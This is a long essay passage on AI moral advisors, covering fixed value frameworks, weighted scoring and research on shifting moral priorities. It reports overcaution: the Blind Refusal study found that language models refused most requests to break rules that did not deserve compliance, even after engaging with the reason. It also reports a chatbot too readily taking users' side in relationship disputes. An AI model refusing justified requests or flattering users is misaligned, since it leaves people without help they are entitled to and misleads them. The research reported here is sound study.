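# Whether AI moral advisors can adapt to individual and situational moral priorities

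## What it means for a moral advisor to adapt

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that helps a person make a moral decision without making it for them, such as whether to report a colleague, how much to give to charity, or whether to move an ageing father into a care home. Two people who face the same choice can agree on every fact and still choose differently, because one cares more about loyalty and the other more about fairness. The same person may also put loyalty first in one situation and fairness first in a later one, without thinking she was wrong the first time. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether an AI system could adapt to these differences, whether it should, and what it would need to do so.

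The term "artificial moral advisor" comes from Giubilini and Savulescu's 2017 paper, *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*. The paper describes software that takes in a user's moral criteria, gathers the relevant facts, and recommends the option that best meets those criteria. In its simplest example, a user wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. The software finds out and recommends a bin, and the user decides whether to use it.

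Other AI systems settle moral questions without consulting the people concerned. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of content moderation, where AI helps decide which speech is permissible. A moderation system that adapted its standard to each poster's values would fail at its purpose, which is to hold everyone to the same rules. An advisor, by contrast, helps one person make a decision that they will have to answer for, so there is at least some reason for it to start from what that person cares about.

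### How people came to ask chatbots

Giubilini and Savulescu pictured a dedicated program, something like a restaurant-finding app with moral settings. Instead, people got general-purpose chatbots, which reached a mass public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some people have since used them to build their own dedicated programs. In a 2026 report on AI in Americans' personal lives, Newsday described a human resources executive, Scott Criqui, who uploaded a statement of his values and his personality test results to make an AI "personal coach" that he uses to check big decisions.

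The same report cites a poll by Elon University and The Washington Post in which 27% of Americans said they take personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots. That category is wider than moral advice (it includes entertainment and romantic chat), but nearly 60% of those who regularly use chatbots for such queries called them very or moderately helpful for making personal decisions. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gives a closer measure. In a sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, about 6% came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money made up three quarters of those, and ethics was one of five topics that made up the rest. The ethics share probably understates how much moral advice people seek, because each conversation was counted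 only under its most prominent topic, so a man asking whether he may leave his sick wife would most likely have counted under relationships.

Such requests also seem to be growing. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,000 messages that 52 people donated from their own chat histories. Among the subjective personal questions, requests for the AI to supply the judgment or make the decision rose over time, and the donors underestimated how often they made them. Yet most people say they would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, according to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, though a study at the Wharton business school found that attitudes change once people see how good the advice can be. Many users in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) said chatbots helped them think through moral dilemmas, and some questioned whether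 AI should have any part in shaping moral beliefs.

Advising and deciding are harder to separate in these conversations than in the definition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, describes exchanges in which users kept asking things like "am I doing the right thing", received firm verdicts on their spending, dating and careers, and adopted those verdicts as their own standards. These users were formally free to decide for themselves, but in practice they let the chatbot decide. "Advisor" therefore describes a role that the same chatbot can have in one conversation and not in another.

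The software behind these chatbots is a language model, a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it better predicts what comes next. Further training rewards the kinds of answer that the developers want. The model's response to a moral question depends on its parameters and the text it is given, so developers can adapt it by changing either. Anthropic trained Claude further after finding that it too readily took the user's side in accounts of relationship trouble. The company created artificial conversations of that kind, had the model write two answers to each, and had a second copy of the model grade them against the company's written account of how Claude should behave. The next version showed this excessive agreement half as often in relationship guidance,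 although other things had also changed between the versions. Developers and users can instead add to the text that the model reads, as Criqui's coach does, with instructions, earlier conversations or a description of the user. Adding text is much cheaper than training, and the text can differ for every person and every question.

### Facts, considerations and weights

Suppose a woman, Ruth, lives a long flight away from her parents. She cares about both the climate and her family. In spring she decides against flying home for a holiday visit because of the emissions. In autumn her mother is dying, and she books the same flight within the hour.

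Three things could have changed between spring and autumn: the facts of the case, the considerations those facts make relevant, and the weight of each consideration.

The facts certainly changed, and a change in the facts is no trouble for a fixed moral framework, which is a set of principles, and a way of combining them, that stays the same while the facts fed into it change. Here is a very crude one. It takes the good that a flight does the family, F, and the harm that it does the climate, C, multiplies each by a weight, and subtracts:

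score = (family weight × F) − (climate weight × C)

If the score is above zero, the advice is to fly. In this example, both weights are 1 and the climate harm is 5 (the numbers are invented). The holiday visit does the family 3 units of good, so the score is −2 and Ruth should stay at home. The last visit does 9 units of good, so the score is +4 and she should go. The advice changes even though the framework stays the same. Most of Giubilini and Savulescu's own examples are of this sort. The people in them already know what they care about and lack only information, such as which eggs come from hens that really do range freely or which restaurants avoid intensively farmed meat.

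Considerations are harder. Perhaps Ruth once promised her mother that she would not let her die alone. In spring the promise had no bearing on anything. In autumn it does, and it is not simply a larger helping of F. It is a different sort of reason, and the formula has no term for it. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, make a related point about killing in self-defence, which breaks the rule "do not kill" and yet calls for a different verdict from killing for gain. Someone has to understand the context to see why. Kilov and colleagues use the term moral sensitivity for the ability to pick out the features of a situation that matter morally, and an advisor whose designers closed the list of considerations in advance has that ability only as far as the list goes. (Some philosophers go further and hold that a feature which counts for an act in one case may count for nothing,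 or against it, in another. The name for this view is holism about reasons.)

Moral priorities can also change. A moral priority, or weight, is how much one moral consideration counts against others in a decision. Suppose there were no promise and a few days together would do the family the same 3 units of good in either season, but Ruth counts family three times as heavily now that her mother is dying. The score is 3 × 3 − 5, which is +4 again, and she flies. A framework that still used her spring weights would have recommended staying home.

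Tripling F and tripling the weight on F give the same score, and Ruth buys the same plane ticket either way, so we can't tell from her choice alone which one happened. Telling them apart would take a measure of what the visit is worth to the family that doesn't depend on what she chose. This favours fixed frameworks, at least at first, because much of what looks like a change in priorities may be the same priorities applied to new facts. The framework is in question only when new facts can't explain the change, either because the case involves a consideration the framework lacks or because its existing considerations now trade off at a different rate. One could add a rule, such as "family counts triple when a parent is dying", but how far such repairs can go is one of the main points in dispute.

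### Adapting to the case and adapting to the person

Situational adaptation changes which considerations count, or how much, according to the case, while personal adaptation changes their weights according to who is deciding. Ruth's brother Daniel lives in the same city as she does and has refused to fly for ten years. He has the same dying mother and could take the same plane, but after a bad night he decides to say goodbye by video. He and Ruth face the same facts but weigh them differently. If an advisor gave them both the same recommendation, one of them would be getting advice based on someone else's weights.

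An advisor could adapt to situations without adapting to individuals, or the reverse. A strict religious advisor might treat a holiday and a deathbed differently but give every believer the same advice in each. An app with one slider for climate and one for family, which Ruth sets when she installs it, would give her and Daniel different advice, but it would still use her spring settings in the autumn. Settings like these are static values, which the user enters once and the system uses until the user changes them.

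People's behavior can change without their priorities changing. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) describe a diner, Flora, who is trying to order an ethical lunch. She may conclude that she ought to be a vegetarian but order the roast beef because she can't resist it. She may choose the local beef because she falsely believes it has a smaller carbon footprint than the imported salmon. Or she may decide that she has been wrong to rank human welfare so far above that of animals. Her priorities have changed only in the last case. In the first two, she fails by her own standards because of weak will or a false belief, so an advisor that inferred her values from those choices would get them wrong.

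Reminding someone of a consideration they have overlooked can look, to an observer, like introducing a new one. In another of O'Neill and colleagues' examples, Flora wonders whether to eat the chicken that her grandmother has lovingly cooked, and the assistant reminds her to think of her grandmother's feelings. Flora has regretted overlooking the cook's feelings before, so by her own standards the consideration already applied and she had failed to notice it.

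A rough test is to tell people what they missed and see whether they change their choice. If Ruth had booked the spring holiday at midnight because a fare sale was ending, a reminder about emissions might well have made her cancel. In autumn, she flies even though she knows about the emissions. The test works less well for biases. Flora feels more sympathy for cows than for chickens and regards this as a bias. Someone else with the same feeling could hear the same facts about chickens and defend the feeling as a considered view. An advisor can't determine which of these two views to treat as the error by reminding people of the facts.

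### Three kinds of system and four positions

Volkman and Gabriels sort the proposals using a classification by the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers. In exhaustive enhancement, the machine makes the moral judgment and people improve by doing as it directs. In auxiliary enhancement, the machine works from the user's own commitments and offers a result, and the user decides. In Socratic enhancement, the machine questions the user's reasoning, for instance by asking what a word means or whether two claims contradict each other, and the user arrives at the judgment. An exhaustive system is not an advisor in the sense used here, so the dispute about adaptation is between auxiliary and Socratic designs, and among auxiliary designs.

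Four positions have emerged in that dispute. Giubilini and Savulescu would keep the framework fixed and let each user fill it with their own values. The system would then resemble an impartial, fully informed "ideal observer" who shares the user's principles. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, answer that people have no fixed values to enter and that shifting priorities are a useful feature of human thinking. They add that a machine able to follow those priorities into every situation might as well count as general intelligence, meaning competence across nearly all the intellectual tasks people can do, including new ones. The third position is that the system should learn a person's priorities from what that person has done and said. O'Neill and colleagues list inferring values from observed choices among the possible methods, but call the efforts of the time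 very rudimentary. The fourth position is that an advisor should question people's priorities instead of following them. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, wants AI to strengthen a person's capacity to decide reflectively. Volkman and Gabriels propose a set of AI conversation partners, each trained in a different wisdom tradition, such as Stoicism or Buddhism, and each with its own point of view.

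## A fixed framework filled in with each user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu base their case for a fixed framework on the ways people fall short of standards they already hold. Often people lack the facts, as with the free-range eggs, but they may also lack the time to think, or an irrelevant feeling may interfere. A machine with the person's standards and the relevant facts could help with all three problems without needing any moral insight of its own.

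One of their examples is government quarantine. Most people think it is wrong to restrict liberty with unnecessary quarantines. But governments imposed military quarantines during outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s, and not for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which sickened and killed more people. Sudden outbreaks alarm people more than slow, familiar diseases do. If that explains the difference, people held the same principle throughout but applied it badly, and an advisor that adapted to their shifting priorities would have repeated the mistake.

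### The ideal observer

The model for the advisor comes from moral philosophy. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and is "omnipercipient", Firth's term for being able to picture and use all those facts at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. The facts have to be non-ethical because the definition would be circular if the observer needed to know beforehand which acts were right. The philosopher Kawall explains that, on theories like this one, acts are right because the observer would favour them, so the observer isn't merely detecting a rightness that was already there.

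An old complaint against Firth's ideal observer is that no human being fits the description. In response, Giubilini and Savulescu propose building a machine that comes closer. They take no stand on what moral words mean and borrow only the observer's features, with one large change. Firth's observer is absolute, so its verdict is the same whoever asks, while the advisor's verdict depends on the user's principles. Its advice "You ought to go to that restaurant" is short for "if these are your principles, you ought to go to that restaurant".

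The advisor has the other features in a weaker form. No software can gather every fact, so the user's values determine which facts are worth gathering. The advisor favours nobody unless the user instructs it to. It has no emotions, though it may advise that compassion or anger is the fitting response. One could check its consistency, since it gives the same advice whenever the criteria, relevant facts and type of request are the same. The human user supplies the remaining feature, being normal.

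### From the user's values to a recommendation

A user who knows her principles can enter them directly. A user who wants to be a good Catholic, but isn't sure what that requires in a given case, can choose a version that Catholic experts have filled in, and there could be a utilitarian version too. Most people have no moral theory, so the software would ask them what they find appropriate in various circumstances, work out a set of rules from their answers, and store them for later. It could also ask which criteria the user wants to apply on a particular occasion, so the values need not be quite as static as critics of the proposal suggest. It could also store the values of people close to the user and, for example, remind a man booking a restaurant that his partner is a vegetarian.

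The software then gathers the facts that those values make relevant, such as what a restaurant pays its staff. It also estimates the consequences of each option, which people mostly guess at. These consequences alone decide the choice for a strict utilitarian, while for a religious user the software weighs them alongside other criteria, according to how much they matter to that person. It then ranks the options by how well they meet the user's standards and marks the best one.

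The advisor adapts to the user only within limits that the user does not set. Giubilini and Savulescu worry that an advisor which accepted any values would serve even a psychopath, so they would have a panel of moral experts program in some "moral filters". These baseline constraints would restrict both the values a user may enter and the advice the software gives, so that it would not, for example, advise killing or stealing. The justification is political, in that liberal societies already enforce mutual respect, tolerance and the protection of life, even on people whose own morality does not include them. This justification does not require anyone to settle the nature of ethics first.

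The advisor is "quasi-relativist" because its advice depends on the user's values, but only within a boundary that is the same for everyone. Giubilini and Savulescu do not think relativism is a defensible theory of ethics. They regard a relativist advisor as a practical first step, and hope later versions will tell users what moral leaders chose in similar situations and perhaps try to persuade them.

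### Weights and scores

An earlier proposal, Savulescu and Maslen's *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (2015), describes the arithmetic more explicitly. The user gives each value on a list a weight between 0 and 1. Klincewicz's *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2016) quotes the list, which was not meant to be complete: respecting other people's autonomy, helping others, not harming others, fairness, legality, environmental protection, family and other close relationships, keeping promises and commitments, and making sure that overall benefits outweigh overall costs. Someone who cares very much about not harming others, a bit about the law and not at all about the environment might enter 1, 0.5 and 0. The system then rates how far each course of action would uphold or compromise each value, from 1 (fully uphold) to −1 (fully compromise), and multiplies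 the rating by the user's weight.

The natural last step is to add up the scaled results. With the baseline constraints included, the framework is then:

S(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a), for each option a that the constraints allow

Here S(a) is the total score of option a, w₁ is the weight that the user gives to the first value, and v₁(a) is how well the option serves that value. The system recommends the option with the highest total. The formula for Ruth's flight was a case of this one with two values and no constraints.

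Take two café workers, Maya and Ben, who each discover that a friend on their shift has been taking money from the till. Both give fairness a weight of 1 and legality 0.3. Maya gives close relationships 0.8 and Ben gives them 0.2. (The numbers are invented.)

| Option | Fairness | Relationships | Legality | Maya's total | Ben's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the owner | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
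| Get the friend to pay it back | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Say nothing | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.05 |
| Secretly take it from the friend's wallet and refill the till | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The system advises Ben to tell the owner. Maya's highest-scoring option is to go through her friend's wallet, but a constraint against stealing rules that out, so the system advises her to get the friend to pay the money back. The same framework gives two people different advice about the same facts.

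Only the list of values, the adding up and the constraints are fixed, so the framework is less rigid than it sounds. The crude formula for Ruth's flight had no term for her promise to her dying mother, but Savulescu and Maslen's list has an entry for promises, which adds nothing to the total unless a promise is at stake. A defender of fixed frameworks can answer many counterexamples this way, by pointing to a value already on the list or by adding one.

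The sum also spares the designer from writing a separate rule for each combination of values. Nine values can form 502 combinations of two or more, but the sum needs only nine weights to cover them all. It assumes that each value counts for the same amount whatever else is present, an assumption many philosophers reject. But if the assumption holds even roughly, the machine needs nothing like general intelligence. Savulescu and Maslen have in mind what they call weak AI, software that gathers and processes data to assist a human decision. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) still takes this approach, using a formal logic to combine a weighted medical assessment with ethical principles in a dilemma about a patient.

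The difficult part is filling in the middle columns of the table. Somebody has to decide that telling the owner compromises the friendship completely, and Maya might disagree because she thinks a real friend would stop him before he got into worse trouble. The advice she gets would then flip, even though her weights stayed the same. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this happens. One of its examples is a parent choosing between a promotion and more time with the children. A parent who puts family first could refuse the promotion to be present, or accept it to provide for the children. For each of eight everyday dilemmas, the researchers had a language model argue for both options from each of two competing values. They kept only material for which human readers, who had not seen the intended answers, could identify the recommended option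 and the value behind it at least 85% of the time. So ordinary readers can recognise the same value behind opposite acts, and even an accurate list of weights leaves much of the moral judgment to be made.

### What the user is supposed to gain

The first benefit Giubilini and Savulescu claim is that the advisor would help people overcome the limits of their attention. People rely on emotions partly as a shortcut for calculations they have no time to make, and partly because emotions draw their attention to what matters. Disgust can alert someone to antisocial behaviour, but people can also feel it towards something harmless, as those disgusted by homosexuality do. The advisor would do the calculation itself and point out the features that matter by the user's own standards. This is plausible for simple choices, such as those about eggs and recycling bins, but Giubilini and Savulescu concede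 that in many complex situations people were still better at this than any software of the time.

The advice is consistent because the weights don't shift with the user's mood. An egalitarian whose judgments of particular people are distorted by racist intuitions would get advice based on her egalitarianism. Savulescu and Maslen would also have the system warn a sleep-deprived user that his current assessment may not match his more enduring principles, because tiredness makes people more willing to put overall benefit first. This design assumes that the values users enter are their real ones and that departures from them are errors, which Liu and colleagues deny.

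Both papers also claim that such a system would increase users' autonomy, because its advice follows from their beliefs and they can refuse it. Savulescu and Maslen add that choosing the weights makes people reflect on what they value. Klincewicz objects that a system that follows its user's values so closely can't correct them. He imagines a white American, John, who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and, being racist, does not report it. John sincerely gives fairness and benevolence the maximum weight, so the system advises him to report the officer. He ignores the advice because he thinks Chinese people don't count in such situations. Filtering the values that users enter wouldn't help, since there is nothing wrong with the ones John entered. Savulescu and Maslen also propose that the system adjust its weights to fit the user's conduct, but for John that would reduce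 the weight of fairness and make the advice worse.

Giubilini and Savulescu answer this sort of worry with reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit. Suppose a user enters utilitarian principles and the advisor tells her to give half her income to charity, which she finds absurd. She may decide that giving a lot is a duty after all, and settle on giving a third. That would be narrow reflective equilibrium, since she adjusts her judgments and principles within one moral outlook. Or she may conclude that a theory this demanding can't be right and consider others, which would be a move towards wide reflective equilibrium. In either case, advice that she finds hard to accept is useful because it follows from what she said she believed.

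Liu and colleagues doubt that people would react like that, because nothing compels a user to think again and people tend to accept advice that suits the views they already have. Park and colleagues offer some evidence to the contrary. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, showed them three AI advisors for each dilemma, and asked which they would rather consult. Participants most often chose the advisor that argued from the value they had ranked higher but recommended the option that this value would normally count against. It received 40% of choices, about eight percentage points more than the advisor whose argument and recommendation both matched the person's values. People are apparently willing to hear an unexpected conclusion from an advisor that starts from their own values. However, the study did not ask participants to revise their principles, and the researchers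 inferred the "expected" option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have favoured the other option from the start.

### Constraints and their exceptions

Liu and colleagues test the baseline constraints with two cases. In the first, the experts program in "avoid racial discrimination", and a user wants to favor minority-owned businesses. Read literally, the constraint forbids this preference, although she may well hold it because she opposes discrimination. In the second, the experts program in "avoid all violence", and a bystander could tackle an armed attacker in the street before he hurts someone. The constraint forbids this too, because tackling him is violent.

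Constraints remove one of the shopper's values and one of the bystander's options from the formula before scoring begins, and neither of them can restore what was removed by changing the weights. A constraint acts like an infinite weight that no other consideration can outweigh, which is why it is useful against the psychopath.

Giubilini and Savulescu anticipated this problem, at least for killing and stealing. They accept that both are sometimes permissible, for instance to defend others or to save someone from starving, but reply that such cases are very rare and that an advisor that is unreliable in them can still be useful for everything else. As long as users know the advisor is unreliable in these cases, they are no worse off than they would be without it. Later software might also learn to recognize the exceptions, for example by distinguishing killing a man who is about to blow up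 a building from killing in a terrorist attack.

Liu and colleagues answer that moral values conflict every day, and that an advisor would have to handle several principles at once, each with its own exceptions. The first point doesn't count against the formula, because the weights are meant to settle conflicts among a user's own values. Only a conflict with a constraint defeats the formula, and how often that happens depends on how broadly the experts word the constraint. "Do not advise killing" will misfire about as rarely as Giubilini and Savulescu suppose, but "Avoid racial discrimination" could misfire whenever someone shops, hires or gives to charity. The reply that such conflicts are rare therefore works best for narrow constraints, which rule out the least advice. An advisor with filters only against killing and stealing, for example, would still help a landlord find a polite way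 to reject tenants on the basis of race.

One could write the exceptions into the constraint, as the law does with self-defence, and that would probably resolve the bystander case. The shopper's case is harder because people disagree about whether preferring minority-owned businesses is a form of discrimination or a remedy for it. The experts would have to take a side, and every user would be bound by their choice. Liu and colleagues raise this problem for baseline constraints in general, arguing that whoever programs them privileges some moral principles over others without settled agreement on which deserve it. Giubilini and Savulescu can reply that liberal states do the same, but a state's laws usually leave room for appeal, and Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal includes no appeal against the panel.

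The claim that users are no worse off also assumes that the advisor stays silent about exceptional cases, but current chatbots often refuse to help with them. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 configurations of language models from early 2026 on requests for help breaking rules. In most of the 1,290 cases, the rule did not deserve compliance because the authority behind it was illegitimate, the rule was indefensible, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The models refused 75.4% of those requests. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reason that undermined the rule but still declined to help.

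These figures combine four kinds of case, and only the last kind is a justified exception to a sound rule. The users also wanted help carrying out a decision, not just advice. And since the researchers generated the cases for the test, the results don't show how often such cases occur in life. They are relevant to the hope that better software will handle the exceptions. The models could often recognise the reason for an exception, so recognition can't be the only obstacle. Developers have also trained them to refuse. That caution has some justification, because an advisor usually has only the user's account of the facts, and if it makes exceptions for good reasons, users can also get them by lying convincingly.

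Limiting an advisor to one field makes the problem smaller. Despite their criticism, Liu and colleagues see more promise in an advisor for doctors, because clinical ethics already has a widely used framework of four principles (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice), along with trained ethicists and plenty of records. They still expect problems. IBM's Watson, which Giubilini and Savulescu had cited as a model, recommended cancer treatments based only on how long a patient would survive free of disease, so it could not account for anything else the patient might value. IBM shelved the project in 2020.

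### Fixed limits and learned weights

A more recent design keeps the limits fixed but not the weights. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) describes a system in which a language model would learn a universal layer and a local layer. The universal layer sets a moral threshold, which the model would learn from philosophical writing that rejects relativism and from cases where a respectable principle leads to an indefensible conclusion, such as the utilitarian argument for killing one person to give their organs to five others.

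Yaacov's threshold applies to arguments, while Giubilini and Savulescu's constraints apply to values and advice. This difference might help the shopper. An argument for choosing a minority-owned business because its owners have faced discrimination could pass, while an argument from contempt for some other group could not, even if both led to the same shop. But a system that admits or excludes arguments on their merits is making moral judgments, which the original advisor was supposed to leave to its user. The threshold also isn't neutral. Deontology, the family of theories built on duties, can support refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, but Yaacov would exclude that refusal, so a strict deontologist would not find her own answer among the options.

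The local layer takes in material such as religious texts and professional codes, as long as it stays within the threshold. It also learns from a community's moral choices how that community weighs considerations in different contexts. For example, people in a low-crime society may put privacy ahead of security, while people in a high-crime one may accept some loss of privacy for safety. The design would adapt to situations and cultures. But the weights belong to a community rather than an individual, so Ruth and her brother Daniel, who live in the same city and disagree about flying, would presumably get the same ones.

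Yaacov also objects to applying weights learned in advance, even weights that vary with context, because thinking a case through can change one's view of what is at stake, and then the old weights no longer fit. His system would therefore start by identifying the people and claims involved and looking for a way to satisfy all of them. It would weigh the competing reasons only if it found none. In one of his examples, one patient wants a breeze and another in the same room is sensitive to cold, so a robot nurse puts a quiet fan beside the first instead of opening the window. A weighted sum only ranks options already listed, so it could not have produced the fan solution. Yaacov's proposal is a conceptual sketch with no working system, and it leaves open how the machine should choose when the weights are close or people dispute them.

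## The objection that people have no fixed values to enter

An advisor that works from the user's own values needs the user to have values that hold still long enough for her to enter them. Liu and colleagues argue that people don't have values like that. Their argument has six steps:

1. People hold several moral values at once, and these compete.
2. Which value guides a judgment depends on the time, the framing of the question, and the person's experience.
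3. People partly construct their values in the act of choosing, from the options and circumstances in front of them.
4. So there is no unbiased moment at which a person could enter their true values.
5. This flexibility is useful, because people need it to respond to new and complicated social situations. It isn't a defect for an advisor to correct.
6. So an advisor with static values misreads its user.

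They also claim that a system able to predict each person's priorities in every situation would amount to artificial general intelligence. This claim is about how hard it is to follow shifting priorities, and it could be wrong even if these six steps are right.

One example is someone who watches the video of George Floyd's murder and comes to care far more about racial equality. She can change her settings, but people often notice such shifts late, so she may already have acted on advice that no longer fits her. She also has to work out what else to change. Racial equality overlaps with justice and with holding officials to account, but if the advisor adds up separately weighted values, raising one weight doesn't change the others.

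### Valuing acts and valuing outcomes

Much of the evidence for shifting priorities comes from a theory that Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, and Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adapted from research on how brains and machines learn from reward. On this theory, people value their options in two ways. In model-free valuation, they value the act itself, based on how such acts have turned out before. In model-based valuation, they predict what the act will lead to this time and value that outcome. A woman may refuse to lie to a friend because lying feels wrong, or because she expects this lie to hurt him later.

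Model-free learning needs only one line of arithmetic:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose honesty has a value of 0 for a man whose learning rate is 0.2. He tells a friend that her outfit is out of style and she looks upset, which counts as an outcome of −1, so the value of honesty drops to −0.2. But she had also just read an unpleasant text message. Model-free learning ignores the message, while model-based learning would put her mood down to it and leave honesty alone. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, use this example (without the numbers) and assume that people mix the two methods:

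value of an option = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

Here w is the model-based method's share of control, not a moral weight. Liu and colleagues argue that this share changes with incentives, experience, time, goals and task complexity. The same person can therefore give different answers to two cases with the same structure.

Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to stop it is to drop a large man in front of it. People are much less willing to approve of pushing him off a footbridge than of releasing a trapdoor under him, although both kill one and save five. The theory was meant to explain results like this. Crockett's explanation is partly that pushing people has led to distress and punishment in the past, while flipping switches has not. Cushman also cites an experiment in which people performed pretend harms, such as firing a fake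 gun or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so the act itself apparently bothered them.

Some of the evidence has since weakened. An older version of the theory links rule-based judgments to quick, effortless thinking and cost-benefit judgments to slow, effortful thinking. It predicts that rushing, distracting or tiring people will make them favour rules. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants and found an effect in the predicted direction that was not statistically significant. This weakens the claim that time and mental load move people between moral outlooks, but it doesn't refute the model-free account, which divides judgments differently.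 It also gives no support to Savulescu and Maslen's idea that tiredness makes people favour overall benefit.

In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, Ayars (2016) objected that people find many acts aversive without thinking them wrong, so moral judgment must involve something more than model-free learning. She also noted that there was very little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgments.

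In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) ran four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas between following a moral rule and breaking it for an apparently greater good, and saw the predetermined consequences of each choice before making the next. In the first experiment, a random half of the participants saw breaking the rule always turn out well and following it always turn out badly, while the rest saw the opposite. The share of choices to break the rule rose from 51.8% to 68.2% in the first group and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% in the second. Many participants had learned which method of deciding to trust, rather than which particular acts to avoid, and the change carried over to real donations and to their moral convictions outside the experiment.

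Tahmasebi and colleagues then tested which kind of learning people used. They had 130 people direct a runaway wagon 125 times, using a faulty computer that sent it down the wrong track 30% of the time. People using model-free learning would judge a choice only by its outcome, while people using model-based learning would allow for the fault. Participants used both, and the average value of w was 0.45. But the effects were small. When the computer worked, people repeated their previous choice 90% of the time after a good outcome and 87% after a bad one.

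The claim that experience shifts moral judgment has better support than it had in 2022, but it is less clear that experience changes people's values. In Maier and colleagues' theory, people learn from their own verdict on how right or wrong their last decision was. If they come to rely less on rules because the rules keep producing results they regard as bad, they have changed their method, but the standard by which they judge results may have stayed the same. *Resource rational contractualism* similarly proposes that thinking about consequences and thinking about the nature of an act are both shortcuts towards one ideal, an arrangement that would benefit everyone involved.

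*Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) concludes from its experiments that people's concept of morality is "continually under construction". Participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save. The groups were the same size but appeared as figures inside the spots of two dice. Feedback taught some participants that the "correct" group was the one with more spots, and others that it was the one with fewer. They learned these arbitrary rules within 30 rounds and kept using them without feedback. In a second experiment, participants dropped the rule when it favoured the smaller group, and saved the larger group instead. These results seem to fit a fixed priority on saving lives, with the rule as a tie-breaker, at least as well as they fit a morality under construction.

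### Different cases and different descriptions

Liu and colleagues also rely on framing effects, citing evidence that people's judgments of what is permissible depend on whether someone causes a harm or merely allows it, and on whether the harm is intentional, involves physical contact, or was inevitable or certain. But most of these factors vary between cases, not between descriptions of the same case. Someone who condemns intentional harm more than accidental harm can be applying a single principle to both, and a fixed framework could include a term for intention.

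In the stricter sense, a framing effect occurs when people judge the same situation differently because of how it is described. *Moral judgment reloaded* cites earlier research in which people lean towards doing nothing when a dilemma uses the word "kill" and towards acting when it uses "save". Order also affects moral judgments. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* reports that people judge a harmful act differently depending on whether they read about the intention or the outcome last. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes order effects as widespread in moral decisions, where people often judge a dilemma differently depending on whether they see it first or second in a pair.

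Psychologists once thought people's moral views were even easier to sway, and that holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk could change them. The Experimental Philosophy Blog now treats those "priming" effects as not real, and argues that framing effects need a separate explanation. The size of framing effects is also disputed. The philosopher Joshua May argues that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin et al., 2019) rejects his estimates and adds that framing would be a problem for moral beliefs even if he were right.

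Framing effects give little support to Liu and colleagues' conclusion. If a user approves of a policy when she reads how many people it will save and rejects it when she reads how many will die, an advisor that adapted to each answer would only be tracking the wording. Giubilini and Savulescu designed their advisor to correct this sort of error. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) note in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that people usually take such effects as a reason to doubt the judgments.

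Liu and colleagues reply that any mental picture of an event is simpler than the event, so people can picture it in several ways, and no objective standard makes one of them superior. They add that an external device can't change how brains do this. The first point has some force when two descriptions bring out different things that matter, such as a protest described as free speech or as a threat to its targets. It has none when the descriptions are equivalent, because the advisor can show the user both and ask whether she wants her answer to depend on the difference. The second point doesn't rule out a device being useful, since a shopping list helps people buy what they need without improving their memory.

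One of their examples counts against them. They cite research in which people paid less attention to causes and intentions when blaming people outside their own group. They present this as flexible representation, but most people who caught themselves doing it would call it prejudice.

Order effects might be better explained by people trying to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man off the bridge may go on to condemn a milder case because she wants her two answers to agree. Kumar and Campbell, who argue that people change their moral opinions by reasoning about consistency, cite order effects as evidence. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* replies that their evidence consists of three papers, all on order effects. The experiments show that the first case influences judgment of the second, but that alone doesn't show why.

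### Praise and blame

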